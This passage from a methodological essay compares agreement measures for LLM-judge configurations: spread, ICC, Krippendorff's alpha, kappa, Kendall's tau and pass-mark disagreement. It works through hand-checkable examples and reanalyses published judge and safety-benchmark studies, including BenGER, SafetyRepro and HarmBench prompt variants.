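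The study then simulated sets of answers with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%. KR-20 averaged 0.01 when every answer had the same chance of satisfying an element, and 0.68 when that chance varied from 10% to 90% between answers. KR-20 can even be higher for a worse judge. It was 0.451 for an error rate of 10% on one set and 0.457 for an error rate of 20% on a more varied set.

KR-20 measures internal consistency in the verdicts of a single judge under a single prompt, not agreement between configurations. The range from 0.01 to 0.68 therefore doesn't show how far an ICC between configurations would move. But an ICC or a generalizability coefficient also depends on the items, because the variance between items appears in both its numerator and its denominator. Evaluators should report that variance with the coefficient, and they shouldn't compare coefficients from different sets of items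 as if they described only the judges.

The max-minus-min spread has no such denominator. If two configurations differ by half a point on every item, the spread is half a point whether the items are nearly identical or very different. This makes the spread easier to compare across sets of items, but it also means the spread can't show whether half a point is large relative to the real differences between the items.

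The spread also depends partly on the items, because scores can't go beyond the ends of the scale. When the judges in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* scored reference answers, the averages for question answering were above 4.5, which left little room for scores to differ between prompting strategies. A small spread on excellent answers may therefore grow when the same configurations score mediocre ones.

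## Do the measures give the same verdict on the same scores?

Two measures can rank the same metrics in opposite orders because they count different kinds of disagreement. An example small enough to check by hand shows how.

### Three metrics and six measures

Suppose four judge configurations score the same five items from 1 to 5 on each of three metrics. Each cell lists one configuration's scores for items 1 to 5 in order.

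| | Configuration 1 | Configuration 2 | Configuration 3 | Configuration 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric A | 2, 3, 4, 5, 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 3 |
| Metric B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 3, 4, 5, 1, 2 | 4, 5, 1, 2, 3 |
| Metric C | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 |

Exact pairwise agreement is the share of matching scores when every configuration is compared with every other on each item. Alpha uses squared differences.

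| | Metric A | Metric B | Metric C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of means | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Mean item spread | 1.0 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Exact pairwise agreement | 50% | 0% | 90% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.81 | −0.19 | 0 |
| Consistency ICC | 1.00 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Absolute ICC | 0.84 | −0.33 | 0 |

Each of the three metrics is the most stable by at least one measure. Metric B has the smallest spread of means, metric C has the smallest item spread and the most exact agreement, and metric A has the highest alpha and ICCs.

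In metric A, three configurations give identical scores and configuration 4 scores every item one point lower. The consistency ICC is 1.00 because it ignores constant differences in severity. The absolute ICC and alpha count the missing point as error, so they are 0.84 and 0.81. Exact agreement is 50% because configuration 4 never matches the other three. It would also be 50% if configuration 4 gave unrelated scores that never matched, so exact agreement can't distinguish a harsh configuration from a useless one. Adding one point to configuration 4's scores would make all six measures show perfect agreement.

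In metric B, every configuration uses each grade once, so all four averages are 3 and the spread of means is zero, but no two configurations give any item the same score. Alpha is negative because scores for the same item differ more than scores picked at random from the whole table. The ICCs are negative because the estimated variance between items is below zero. Many analysts set negative variance estimates to zero, which would make both ICCs 0. The gap between −0.19 and −0.33 has no practical meaning, since all three coefficients indicate that the configurations don't respond to the same differences between items.

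The averages in metric B also match only by a coincidence built into the example. If four configurations with disagreements this large scored five new items, the expected spread of their means would be about 1.6 points. An evaluator who saw only the spread of zero could not tell this.

In metric C, 19 of the 20 scores are 5, and the other is a 4 that one configuration gave item 5. When only one score differs in an otherwise constant table, alpha and both ICCs are exactly zero, however many items the table has. If the other three configurations had also given item 5 a 4, all three coefficients would rise from 0 (no reliability) to 1 (perfect reliability), while the mean item spread would fall only from 0.2 to 0.

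Both readings of metric C are correct. Switching configurations would barely change any score, but the table can't show whether the configurations can distinguish good items from bad ones, as with a low kappa on skewed labels. Safety evaluations often produce tables like this because nearly every verdict may be "no", so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement as well as alpha and kappa.

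The right measure depends on how people will use the scores:

| Use of the scores | Measure | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing an average | Spread of means | The choice of configuration moves A's average by a full point |
| Acting on single scores | Mean item spread | C's scores barely move, B's move by 3.6 points |
| Ranking items that one configuration has scored | Consistency ICC | A's order never changes |
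| Comparing items that different configurations have scored | Absolute ICC | A falls to 0.84 because severity now counts |

The measures also disagree in the same way on scores from human graders. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, three reviewers graded each of 45 exam solutions from 0 to 100. The mean spread per solution was 23.9 points, which suggests poor agreement, but the absolute ICC was 0.84, which suggests good agreement. That ICC is for the average of the three reviewers' scores, and the ICC for a single reviewer is 0.63. Even 0.63 was possible with a spread of almost a quarter of the scale because the solutions varied enough in quality.

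The prevalence effect appears in human labels too. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators judging completeness answered yes in 11.8% of cases, and those answers have a Fleiss' kappa of 0.411 but an AC1 of 0.846.

### Agreement on rankings and pass marks

People often use judge scores to decide which of two systems is better, or whether a system is good enough. An evaluator can measure agreement on these decisions directly.

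Kendall's tau, averaged over all pairs of configurations, is a common measure of agreement between rankings. With the usual correction for ties, tau is 1 for metric A and averages 0 for metric B. It is undefined for metric C because three of the configurations give every item the same score and so don't rank the items.

An average tau can hide a reversal between the two systems that a reader cares about most. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, count reversals for one pair of systems at a time. Let $N_+$ be the number of configurations that score the first system higher, $N_-$ the number that score the second higher, and $n$ the number of configurations. The pair-reversal share is

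$$\frac{\min(N_+, N_-)}{n}$$

This is the share of configurations that go against the majority. It is 0 if no configuration reverses the order and 0.5 if the configurations split evenly.

For a pass mark, they calculate the share of configuration pairs in which one configuration passes the system and the other fails it. If a fraction $p$ of the configurations pass it, there are $np \times n(1-p)$ such pairs out of $n(n-1)/2$, so the share is

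$$\frac{2n}{n-1}\,p(1-p)$$

Suppose the pass mark is an average of 3.5, and four configurations give a system averages of 3.45, 3.48, 3.52 and 3.55. The spread is 0.10, but two averages are below the pass mark and two are above it, so four of the six pairs of configurations (67%) disagree on whether the system passes. If another system's averages are 3.6, 4.0, 4.4 and 4.8, the spread is twelve times as large, but the system passes under every configuration. If people use only the pass-or-fail result, the choice of configuration matters more for the first system.

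The highest possible share is 67% for four configurations and 51% for 48. Moving the pass mark to the median score always produces a value at or near this maximum, so the evaluator needs to base the pass mark on the intended use. The measure also doesn't reflect the size of the gap, so averages of 3.49 and 3.51 count as the same disagreement as 1 and 5.

The judges in BenGER show how these measures can diverge on real scores. Nagl and colleagues had six judge models grade 12 language models' solutions to 15 legal exam tasks, with the same prompt and rubric. Here are the average grades of three of the 12:

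| Judge | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.3 | 66.6 | 49.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 47.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7 | 72.1 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.8 | 83.7 | 62.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.5 | 73.3 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81.5 | 82.2 | 65.1 |
| Spread | 13.5 | 17.1 | 17.3 |

The overall rankings agree well. Each of the other five judges has a Kendall's tau of 0.79 to 0.85 with GPT-5.4-mini, the benchmark's main judge. But Claude Opus 4.7 ranks first under four judges and GPT-5.4 under the other two, so the pair-reversal share for the top two systems is a third. The two systems' averages never differ by more than 3.2 points. With only 15 tasks, each average is uncertain by about 5 points either way, so no judge's scores show which system is better.

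GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash have almost the same spread. A solution needs 50 points to pass, as in German state examinations. If someone applied that mark to the averages, GPT-5.4 would pass under every judge, while DeepSeek V4 Flash would pass under four and fail under two, so 53% of judge pairs would disagree about it.

When each judge applies the pass mark to single solutions, the pass rate averaged over the 12 systems ranges from 58% with Claude Opus 4.7 to 88% with Qwen3.5-397B. A benchmark could use any of these judges and publish a similar order of the systems, but its pass rates would depend heavily on which judge it used.

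Nagl and colleagues also recalculated the pass rates after removing each judge's average difference from the human reviewers. They concluded that this largely restored agreement, but the corrected rates still range from 46% to 62%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro goes from the second-highest rate to the lowest. The judges' average scores suggest that Gemini 3.1 Pro is lenient mainly towards strong answers, so subtracting the same number of points from every score overcorrects the weaker ones. It scores GPT-5.4 about 17 points higher than the judge GPT-5.4-mini does, but the two judges give the weakest system, Llama 4, almost the same average (37.8 and 37.7).

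### SafetyRepro: three models under 48 configurations

Li and colleagues developed their measures to find out how much someone could change a benchmark's result just by choosing its settings. They tested three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Mistral and Yi-1.5) on five benchmarks of truthfulness, social bias, toxic language and needless refusals. Every configuration used the same questions, just under 300 per benchmark.

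The study varied the benchmark harness, not an LLM judge. Harness here means all the software that puts questions to the tested models and scores their answers, not just the code that reads a judge's verdict. The study varied the prompt template, the sampling randomness, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and the scoring method. The scoring method either used pattern matching to find the answer in the model's text or compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers. Four of the benchmarks had 48 configurations. The fifth, CrowS-Pairs, allowed only the probability method and had 12.

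The tested models answered the questions again under each configuration, so their outputs changed along with the scoring, whereas in a judge study the outputs stay fixed. The results therefore can't show how much LLM judges disagree, but the measures work the same way in both kinds of study.

One of the measures is the Score Dispersion Index (SDI), which is the highest score minus the lowest, divided by the mean. Because it shares the weaknesses of any spread expressed as a percentage of the mean, Li and colleagues also publish the lowest, highest and mean scores. Three of their 15 combinations of model and benchmark show how the measures diverge:

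| | Lowest to highest | Spread | SDI | Pairs that differ at 0.5 | Pairs that differ at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral on TruthfulQA | 0.373 to 0.695 | 0.322 | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Mistral on XSTest | 0.505 to 0.933 | 0.428 | 50% | 0% | 8% |
| Qwen on TruthfulQA | 0.140 to 0.693 | 0.553 | 102% | 38% | 0% |

Mistral's spread is wider on XSTest than on TruthfulQA, but its SDI is lower on XSTest because its mean score there is higher. At a pass mark of 0.5, Mistral passes XSTest under all 48 configurations, but its TruthfulQA result is as unstable as possible, with 24 configurations on each side of the mark. Qwen's TruthfulQA scores have the largest spread in the study, yet all of them fall below a pass mark of 0.7.

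The pass-mark figures also show that two configurations account for much of Mistral's wide spread on XSTest. A share of 8% means that only two of the 48 configurations are on the minority side. Mistral scored at least 0.7 under the other 46, and its spread across those would be at most 0.233. All three models have the same lowest score on XSTest, 0.505, which could happen if some settings led each model to give the same answer to every question. An evaluator should check for faults like this before treating a wide spread as a general property of the benchmark.

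Rankings of the three models varied on every benchmark. The table gives the average tau between configurations, the pair-reversal share for the least stable pair of models, and how many of the six possible orders occurred.

| Benchmark | Average tau | Largest pair-reversal share | Orders that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.05 | 0.48 | 5 |
| BBQ | 0.14 | 0.44 | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 0.13 | 0.35 | 5 |
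| XSTest | 0.16 | 0.29 | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.63 | 0.25 | 3 |

On XSTest, all six possible orders of the three models occur, each under at least one judge configuration. XSTest is the least stable of the five benchmarks by number of distinct orders, but its largest pair-reversal share is lower than those of TruthfulQA, BBQ and ToxiGen. The two measures can differ this way because an order is counted even if only one configuration produces it. Like the max-minus-min spread, this count can rise but not fall as the evaluator adds configurations. The pair-reversal share measures how often the order of a pair changes, so a few unusual configurations have little effect on it.

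Excluding the most random sampling setting reduces the number of orders on XSTest from six to five. The count is also slightly arbitrary because Li and colleagues broke ties alphabetically when they listed the orders.

Except on CrowS-Pairs, the values of tau are close to 0, the average for random orders. They are far below the 0.89 from Zhang's judge prompts, but that study ranked six models, some of them far apart, while the three models here are similar in size and often in score. With three models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers tau from 1 to 0.33.

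Part of the instability on TruthfulQA comes from combining two scoring methods that measure different things. All 12 configurations that compare probabilities put the models in the same order. Among the 36 that read the model's text, the largest pair-reversal share is 0.36, and it rises to 0.48 when both methods are included. Combining methods doesn't explain the XSTest result, where all six possible orders occur among the text-based configurations alone.

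### One set of repeated calls, three agreement figures

A judge's agreement with itself can also look very different depending on the measure. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) sent a judge 100 requests to rank ten candidates, then repeated the identical requests at least 24 hours later. The full ranking was the same for 78% of requests and the top candidate for 95%, while 98.6% of all candidate pairs stayed in the same order.

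A ranking of ten candidates contains 45 pairs, and a single swap prevents an exact match. Of the 4,500 pairs, 64 changed order, and these were spread over 22 rankings. Eleven rankings differed by one swap of neighbours, and the other eleven contained the remaining 53 reversals. If reversals were independent, a pairwise agreement of 98.6% would mean that about 52% of the rankings stayed the same. The actual figure was 78% because the reversals were concentrated in a few rankings.

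Zhu and Zhang had decided in advance to require an exact match in 99% of cases, so the judge failed. If they had chosen the measure after seeing the results, they could have used either of the other two figures to call the judge almost perfectly stable. They recommend choosing the measure beforehand, at the level of detail the conclusion needs. Someone who uses only the top candidate should measure agreement on the top candidate, since requiring an exact match would be needlessly strict.

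The requests didn't change, so all of this disagreement is run-to-run noise. The delay didn't cause it, since the median share of exact matches in a later test was 80.5% within a day and 80.0% between days.

An earlier experiment in the same study produced stable scores but unstable rankings. A model read four partial solutions to each arithmetic problem and estimated the probability that each was correct. When the model repeated the task, its estimates changed by a median of only 0.007, but the median rank correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.40. In about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all correct or all wrong, so there was little to rank. The two closest estimates for a problem typically differed by less than a billionth, so even tiny changes could reverse their order.

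Averaging more calls would not have helped much. When Zhu and Zhang simulated estimates based on 500 samples each, the median rank correlation rose only to 0.57. A low rank correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large the gaps between items are, because an unstable ranking doesn't matter if the gaps are too small to matter.

### Agreement on models and on single outputs

Judges often agree more on how models rank than on single outputs. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) measured this gap in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored 32 language models' responses to 100 writing tasks. The judges repeated this at 11 temperature settings, for a total of 105,600 evaluations. The rank correlation between two judges' average scores for the 32 models was about 0.99. The correlation between their scores for a single model's outputs averaged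 0.72, and the absolute ICC averaged 0.67.

The same judges can correlate more strongly on model averages than on individual outputs. Suppose the quality of one model's outputs has a standard deviation (SD) of 1.6 points, and each judge's error on an output has an SD of 1 point. Two judges' scores for those outputs then correlate at 1.6²/(1.6² + 1²), or 0.72. Averaging over 100 outputs reduces the SD of the error to 0.1. If the models' true averages also have an SD of 1.6, the judges' averages correlate at more than 0.99. The calculation assumes that no judge consistently favours one model.

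The wide mix of models also raises the rank correlation. Some models that weren't trained to follow instructions averaged between 1 and 3 points out of 10, while the best averaged 7.8. The gap between 0.99 and 0.72 would probably shrink if the 32 models were all of similar quality.

Song and colleagues attribute the smaller gap between 0.72 and 0.67 to differences in severity, which don't affect an ordinary correlation. This explanation is reasonable, but the ICC also falls when one judge's scores vary more than another's.

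Agreement was lowest for some of the best models. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average score, but the absolute ICC for its outputs was only 0.38. Song and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on surface features such as formatting when the outputs are good. Range restriction could produce the same pattern, because outputs that are all good differ less from one another. But range restriction probably doesn't fully explain the result for DeepSeek-R1, because the judges also differed more in severity when they scored that model. The SD of the three judges' averages was 0.63 points for DeepSeek-R1 and between 0.07 and 0.42 for the nine other models whose figures the study lists.

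For a developer who rewards a model for individual outputs during training, the relevant figure is 0.72 or 0.67, not 0.99.

### The average pair and the worst pair

Most summaries of agreement in a panel of judges average over all pairs, which can hide one judge that disagrees with the rest. *OmniaBench* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents, also reports the worst pair. Five judge models scored 1,102 records of agents at work. The rank correlation between two judges averaged 0.821, but it was 0.756 for the worst pair. When one judge replaces another, the agreement between those two matters, and it could be as low as the worst pair's. The minimum can fall but never rise as judges are added, so, like a max-minus-min spread, it should be reported with the number of judges.

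Shen and colleagues also calculate the mean pairwise difference between the judges' scores for each record and divide it by the highest possible score. The result averages 6.2% over all records but exceeds 26.6% for one record in twenty. With five judges, the mean pairwise difference is between 40% and 60% of the max-minus-min spread, so an average difference of 6.2% means an average spread of 10% to 16% of the highest possible score. For the records above 26.6%, the spread is at least 44%.

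The choice of denominator can make disagreement look much smaller. Each record's total score comes from about nine pass-or-fail rubric criteria worth different numbers of points. The average difference between two judges on a single criterion is only 0.7% of the record's highest possible total. This figure measures how much one criterion adds to the disagreement about the total, not how much the judges disagree about that criterion.

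On single criteria, all five judges agreed in 86.3% of cases, split four against one in 9.3%, and split three against two in 4.4%. Pairwise agreement is therefore about 94%, but Fleiss' kappa is only 0.573. The two measures differ because the labels are skewed. Together they imply that roughly 92% of all individual verdicts had the same label.

None of these figures directly measures agreement on the result the leaderboard shows. OmniaBench counts a task with a rubric as solved only if the agent satisfies every criterion, so one changed verdict can turn a solved task into a failed one while barely changing its total score. The pass-mark formula would measure agreement on that result directly if the evaluator applied it to each task's final result and averaged over the tasks.

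## What does the spread show about brittle and robust metrics?

A metric is brittle if its results change materially across configurations the evaluator considers equally acceptable, so a wide spread across them is direct evidence of brittleness. A narrow spread is weaker evidence of robustness, because the spread is also narrow when nearly every item gets the same score whatever the configuration. Zhang's HarmBench study contains examples of both.

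### Twelve prompts for one definition of harm

Zhang varied the judge's prompt in two ways. With half the prompts, called "atomic", the judge had to split a response into separate claims and call the whole response harmful if any claim gave dangerous, actionable information. With the other half, called "holistic", the judge had to make one overall assessment against a rubric. Half of each group described the judge as an experienced safety expert, and the rest used neutral instructions. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations, and all twelve prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the requested behaviour.

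With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the twelve prompts gave these harmful rates, in percent:

| Tested model | Lowest | Highest | Spread | Odds ratio | Spread without the third wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3 | 37.5 | 24.2 | 3.9 | 18.5 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 4.2 | 10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8 | 21.9 | 17.1 | 5.6 | 13.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9 | 17.7 | 13.8 | 5.3 | 9.6 |
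| MiniMax M2 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | undefined | 4.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The odds of a harmful verdict are the harmful rate divided by the safe rate, and the odds ratio is the highest odds divided by the lowest. DeepSeek V3's result depends most on the prompt when measured by spread, but the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 depend on it more when measured by odds ratio. GPT-4.1's result is the steadiest by either measure. The spread shows how far a published rate could move, while the odds ratio partly allows for the fact that a low rate has less room to fall.

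Rewording alone changed DeepSeek V3's harmful rate by up to 20.1 points among the three atomic prompts with an expert identity. Zhang concludes that wording matters more than the two planned differences between prompts, holistic versus atomic and neutral versus expert identity. The largest spread within one combination of these averages 10.8 points over the six models. The average rate is only 2.9 points higher for holistic prompts than for atomic ones, and 1.5 points higher for neutral prompts than for those with an expert identity.

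That comparison favours wording, because it sets a gap between extremes against gaps between averages of six prompts. Dividing up the variance of DeepSeek V3's twelve rates is fairer. The choice among the three wordings still accounts for most of it (73%), while the choice between atomic and holistic prompts accounts for 18% and the expert identity for less than 2%. Holistic prompts raise DeepSeek V3's rate by an average of 7.2 points over atomic ones, but lower MiniMax M2's average rate from 2.8% to 0.4%. Averaging over all six models hides part of both effects.

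### How a few prompts drive the result

The third wordings produced the four highest rates for both DeepSeek V3 and GLM-5. Without them, DeepSeek V3's spread falls from 24.2 to 18.5 points and GLM-5's from 18.6 to 10.2. Removing four of the twelve prompts at random would also reduce the spreads, but only to 23.0 and 16.9 points on average. An evaluator who had stopped at two wordings per combination would have underestimated GLM-5's sensitivity to the prompt by almost half.

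It isn't clear what the third wordings have in common. Zhang points out that the ones with an expert identity call the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", while the others use phrases such as "senior AI safety evaluator". This can't be the whole explanation, because the neutral third wordings describe no expert, and one of them gave DeepSeek V3 its highest rate. The paper prints the judge's system prompts but only outlines the messages that presented each request and response, so something in those messages could also be the cause.

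Zhang also tested how securely the prompts rank two models, by drawing 1,000 random resamples of the requests and counting how often the prompts gave different rankings of which model was safer. For GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, this happened in 83.6% of resamples. A resample counts if even one prompt differs from the rest, so the order isn't necessarily reversed 83.6% of the time. In the original data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the higher harmful rate under two prompts, GLM-5 under nine, and they tie under one. The figure for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1 is 55.8%, although no prompt gives GPT-4.1 the higher rate in the original data.

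### Intervals that cannot include a negative spread

Zhang used the same resampling method, called a bootstrap, to put 95% intervals around the spreads. DeepSeek V3's interval runs from 20.4 to 28.7 points. Zhang treats intervals above zero as evidence that the rates really differ between prompts. But a spread can never be negative, and it is zero only if all twelve rates are equal, so twelve runs of a single prompt would usually give an interval above zero too, provided the judge's verdicts varied a little between runs.

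GPT-4.1's spread is 2.1 points, with an interval of 0.8 to 3.6 in Zhang's table, although Zhang writes that the interval includes zero. That spread is about eight responses out of 400, and identical configurations could produce one that large if 40 of the responses were toss-ups. Zhang ran the judge at a temperature of 0, which should reduce run-to-run noise but may not remove it. In *MÖVE*, the judge's scores varied between runs even with a temperature of 0 and a fixed random seed. Missing verdicts add to the uncertainty, since between 3.6% and 5.4% of the replies to each prompt did not parse. Neither run-to-run noise nor missing verdicts could plausibly explain DeepSeek V3's spread of 24.2 points.

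A shuffling test would be more informative. If the prompts are interchangeable, it doesn't matter which prompt produced which of a response's twelve verdicts. An evaluator can therefore shuffle the verdicts within each response, recalculate the spread of means, and repeat this many times. If the observed spread is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the prompts differ by more than noise.

The bootstrap also tends to overstate small spreads, because resampling adds random variation to each of the twelve rates, which usually widens the gap between the highest and lowest. HarmBench's cybercrime requests, for example, have a spread of 3.5 points and an interval from 2.5 to 7.3, which extends much further above the estimate than below it.

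### Small spreads and the room to disagree

HarmBench sorts its requests into seven categories, and Zhang calculated a spread for each:

| Category | Requests | Mean harmful rate | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 17.5% | 39.6 |
| Misinformation | 65 | 7.3% | 5.4 |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 5.5% | 4.3 |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 15.0% | 3.5 |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 3.4% | 3.1 |
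| General harm | 22 | 0.8% | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.0% | 0.0 |

Harassment looks perfectly robust because its spread is zero, but its mean rate is also zero. The six models gave 150 responses to these requests, and the judge didn't call any of them harmful under any prompt. Since rates can't be negative, a mean of zero requires all twelve rates to be zero, which leaves no spread. This is a floor effect, in which scores are so close to the bottom of the scale that they have little or no room to differ. A ceiling effect is the same problem at the top. Zhang acknowledges that the harassment result may be a floor effect.

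The bootstrap doesn't reveal the problem, because redrawing the same 25 requests can't produce a harmful verdict when the original set has none. Its interval for harassment is therefore 0.0 to 0.0. Yet if 11% of all similar requests would produce at least one harmful verdict, a random sample of 25 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The result shows that verdicts on these mostly harmless responses agree across prompts, but it provides little evidence about verdicts on responses that contain real harassment.

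Perfect agreement of this kind can disappear on new items. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, GPT-4o Mini judged responses giving advice on subjects such as finance, and it gave every response the same safety verdict in all six languages tested. When the researchers paraphrased the English responses, some verdicts changed. Agreement between versions of the same response was still 98.9%, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.13, so the judge was not consistent about which responses deserved the rarer verdict.

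Cybercrime is better evidence of robustness because its responses left room for disagreement. About 60 of 402 were judged harmful under an average prompt, and the highest and lowest counts differed by about 14. Copyright has a similar mean rate, but its highest and lowest counts differed by nearly 240 out of 600. The floor can't explain this difference between the two categories. Disagreements about individual cybercrime responses may still have cancelled out in the rates.

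The copyright mean may be too low. The category means, weighted by number of requests, give an overall rate of 9.4%, but the average over all models and prompts is 12.2%. If the other category means are right, the copyright mean should be about 28%. The 39.6-point spread still fits the rates for the six models, so the contrast with cybercrime remains.

Copyright also explains most of the overall result. Averaged over the six models, the harmful rate runs from 5.7% to 17.6% across the prompts, a spread of 11.9 points. For the 300 requests outside copyright, the spread is at most about 3.5 points, even if every category reached its extremes under the same two prompts. The prompts therefore mainly change how the judge treats copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the benchmark. Without those requests, the benchmark would look far more robust under the same judge and prompts.

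### A smaller spread with less agreement

Zhang ran a second experiment with three judge models, and the measures of agreement gave conflicting results. The mean spread over the six tested models fell from 13.4 to 11.4 points, which suggests better agreement. But the mean kappa between pairs of configurations fell from 0.62 to 0.47, and the mean Kendall's tau between rankings fell from 0.89 to 0.74. Both of these drops suggest worse agreement.

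An example with 100 responses shows how this can happen. Configuration A calls ten responses harmful. Configuration B calls the same ten harmful and ten more, so their rates differ by 10 points, and kappa is 0.62. Configuration C also calls ten responses harmful, but only five of them are among A's ten. The spread between A and C is zero, but kappa is 0.44. A agrees with B and with C on 90 responses each. The spread depends only on how many responses each configuration flags, while kappa also depends on which ones. (Kappa also falls when harmful verdicts become rarer, but the average rate changed only from 12.2% to about 10.2% in Zhang's data.)

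One tested model may account for nearly all of the fall in the mean spread. An appendix to Zhang's paper lists a second set of spreads for the six models. Their mean and maximum match those from the experiment with three judges. If these spreads come from that experiment, GLM-5's spread fell from 18.6 to 6.4 points, while no other model's changed by more than a point. GLM-5 was also the judge for all four third wordings, which had produced GLM-5's highest rates when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge. GLM-5 may have judged its own responses leniently, in which case the smaller spread would reflect a bias.

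The design can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the judge model, because it changed both together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged with the first two atomic wordings, MiniMax M2 with the first two holistic wordings, and GLM-5 with all the third wordings. Zhang reports that GLM-5 gave higher harmful rates than the other judges, averaging 14.2% compared with 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8.6% for MiniMax M2. But GLM-5 judged with the wordings that produce high rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 17.0% with those same wordings in the main experiment, so GLM-5 appears to be the more lenient of the two. Separating the effects would require running each judge model with each prompt, for a total of 36 configurations.

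### Are concrete criteria steadier?

If brittleness comes from vague criteria, judges should agree more about what they can point to in the text. The results in *MÖVE* partly support this. Three judge models scored 200 outputs on each of several metrics, and alpha was 0.68 for the factual correctness of answers to questions. It was 0.55 for both topic match and the factual correctness of summaries, 0.51 for faithfulness, and 0.42 for noise sensitivity, which concerns errors a system makes when using the documents it is given. For each of these metrics, the average rank correlation between judges was within 0.04 of alpha. If the judges had differed only in severity, the rank correlations would have been much higher than alpha, so the judges must also have disagreed about which outputs were better.

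Factual correctness has two different alphas because the judges applied it to two tasks. The developers suggest that short answers are easier to check than summaries, which can represent a source accurately in many ways. A metric that is robust for one type of output may therefore be brittle for another.

*MÖVE* also shows how a ceiling effect can make a metric look robust. Faithfulness is the steadiest metric by the standard deviation between judges, but the second least steady by alpha. Two of the judges gave it average scores of 0.82 and 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most outputs probably scored near the top. That would keep the judges' scores close together but leave few differences between outputs for them to agree on.

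*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* compares concrete and interpretive criteria more directly. Six judge models answered yes-or-no questions about responses to two kinds of request. The "advice" requests concerned regulated subjects and automated decisions, and the "violence" requests covered violence and other overt harms. The table gives pairwise agreement and alpha for the English responses:

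| Criterion | Advice: agreement | Advice: alpha | Violence: agreement | Violence: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Explanation | 77.1% | 0.54 | 77.2% | 0.52 |
| Warnings | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |
| Helpfulness | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Safety | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 85.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.03 |

The researchers conclude that judges agree more on criteria with explicit signs in the text, such as refusal, than on interpretive ones, such as cultural sensitivity. The two ends of the alpha range support this. Judges can easily see whether a response refuses, and alpha for refusal is 0.90 on the violence requests, where refusals were common. On the same requests, alpha for cultural sensitivity is 0.03, and judges agree 54% of the time, little better than coin tosses would produce.

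The criteria in between fit this pattern less well. The judges agreed much less about warnings in the advice responses, although a warning should be about as easy to spot as an explanation. Alpha was 0.60 for violence, even though safety is open to interpretation. Agreement on helpfulness was 90% in both sets, but alpha was much lower for advice, where one verdict was much more common. The items seem to matter as much as the wording of the criterion.

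A single judge may also explain much of the low alpha for safety in the advice responses. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of them unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. If the other five judges had rated every response safe and Haiku had rated 79% of them unsafe, pairwise agreement would have been 74%, the same as the observed figure. The low alpha is therefore consistent with five judges sharing one idea of safety and Haiku using another. Recalculating agreement with each judge left out in turn would show how much of the disagreement comes from one judge.

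Nagl and colleagues report another exception in BenGER, although it concerns agreement between a judge and human graders, not between judge configurations. Their judge agreed least with the graders on formal correctness and terminology, which sound more concrete than the quality of a legal argument. These criteria are worth only 2 and 3 points out of 100, so the low agreement may partly reflect how little the scores could vary.

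### Items with more than one reasonable rating

A reliable judge may still show a wide spread when an item has more than one correct rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a single rater could consider several ratings of an item correct. The paper attributes this to items that lack context or instructions that incompletely define the quality being rated. Unlike ordinary disagreement between raters, rating indeterminacy can arise with just one careful rater.

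Most judge prompts nevertheless require a single verdict, which Guerdan and colleagues call forced choice. The alternative is to ask for a response set, meaning every rating that the judge considers reasonable. In a simplified version of their model, suppose that all configurations agree about the response sets. A share $\theta_H$ of responses can only be called harmful, and a share $\theta_B$ could reasonably be called either harmful or safe. If configuration $c$ resolves a fraction $f_c$ of the open cases as harmful, its harmful rate is

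$$r_c = \theta_H + f_c\,\theta_B$$

and the spread of means is

$$R_M = \theta_B\,(f_{max} - f_{min})$$

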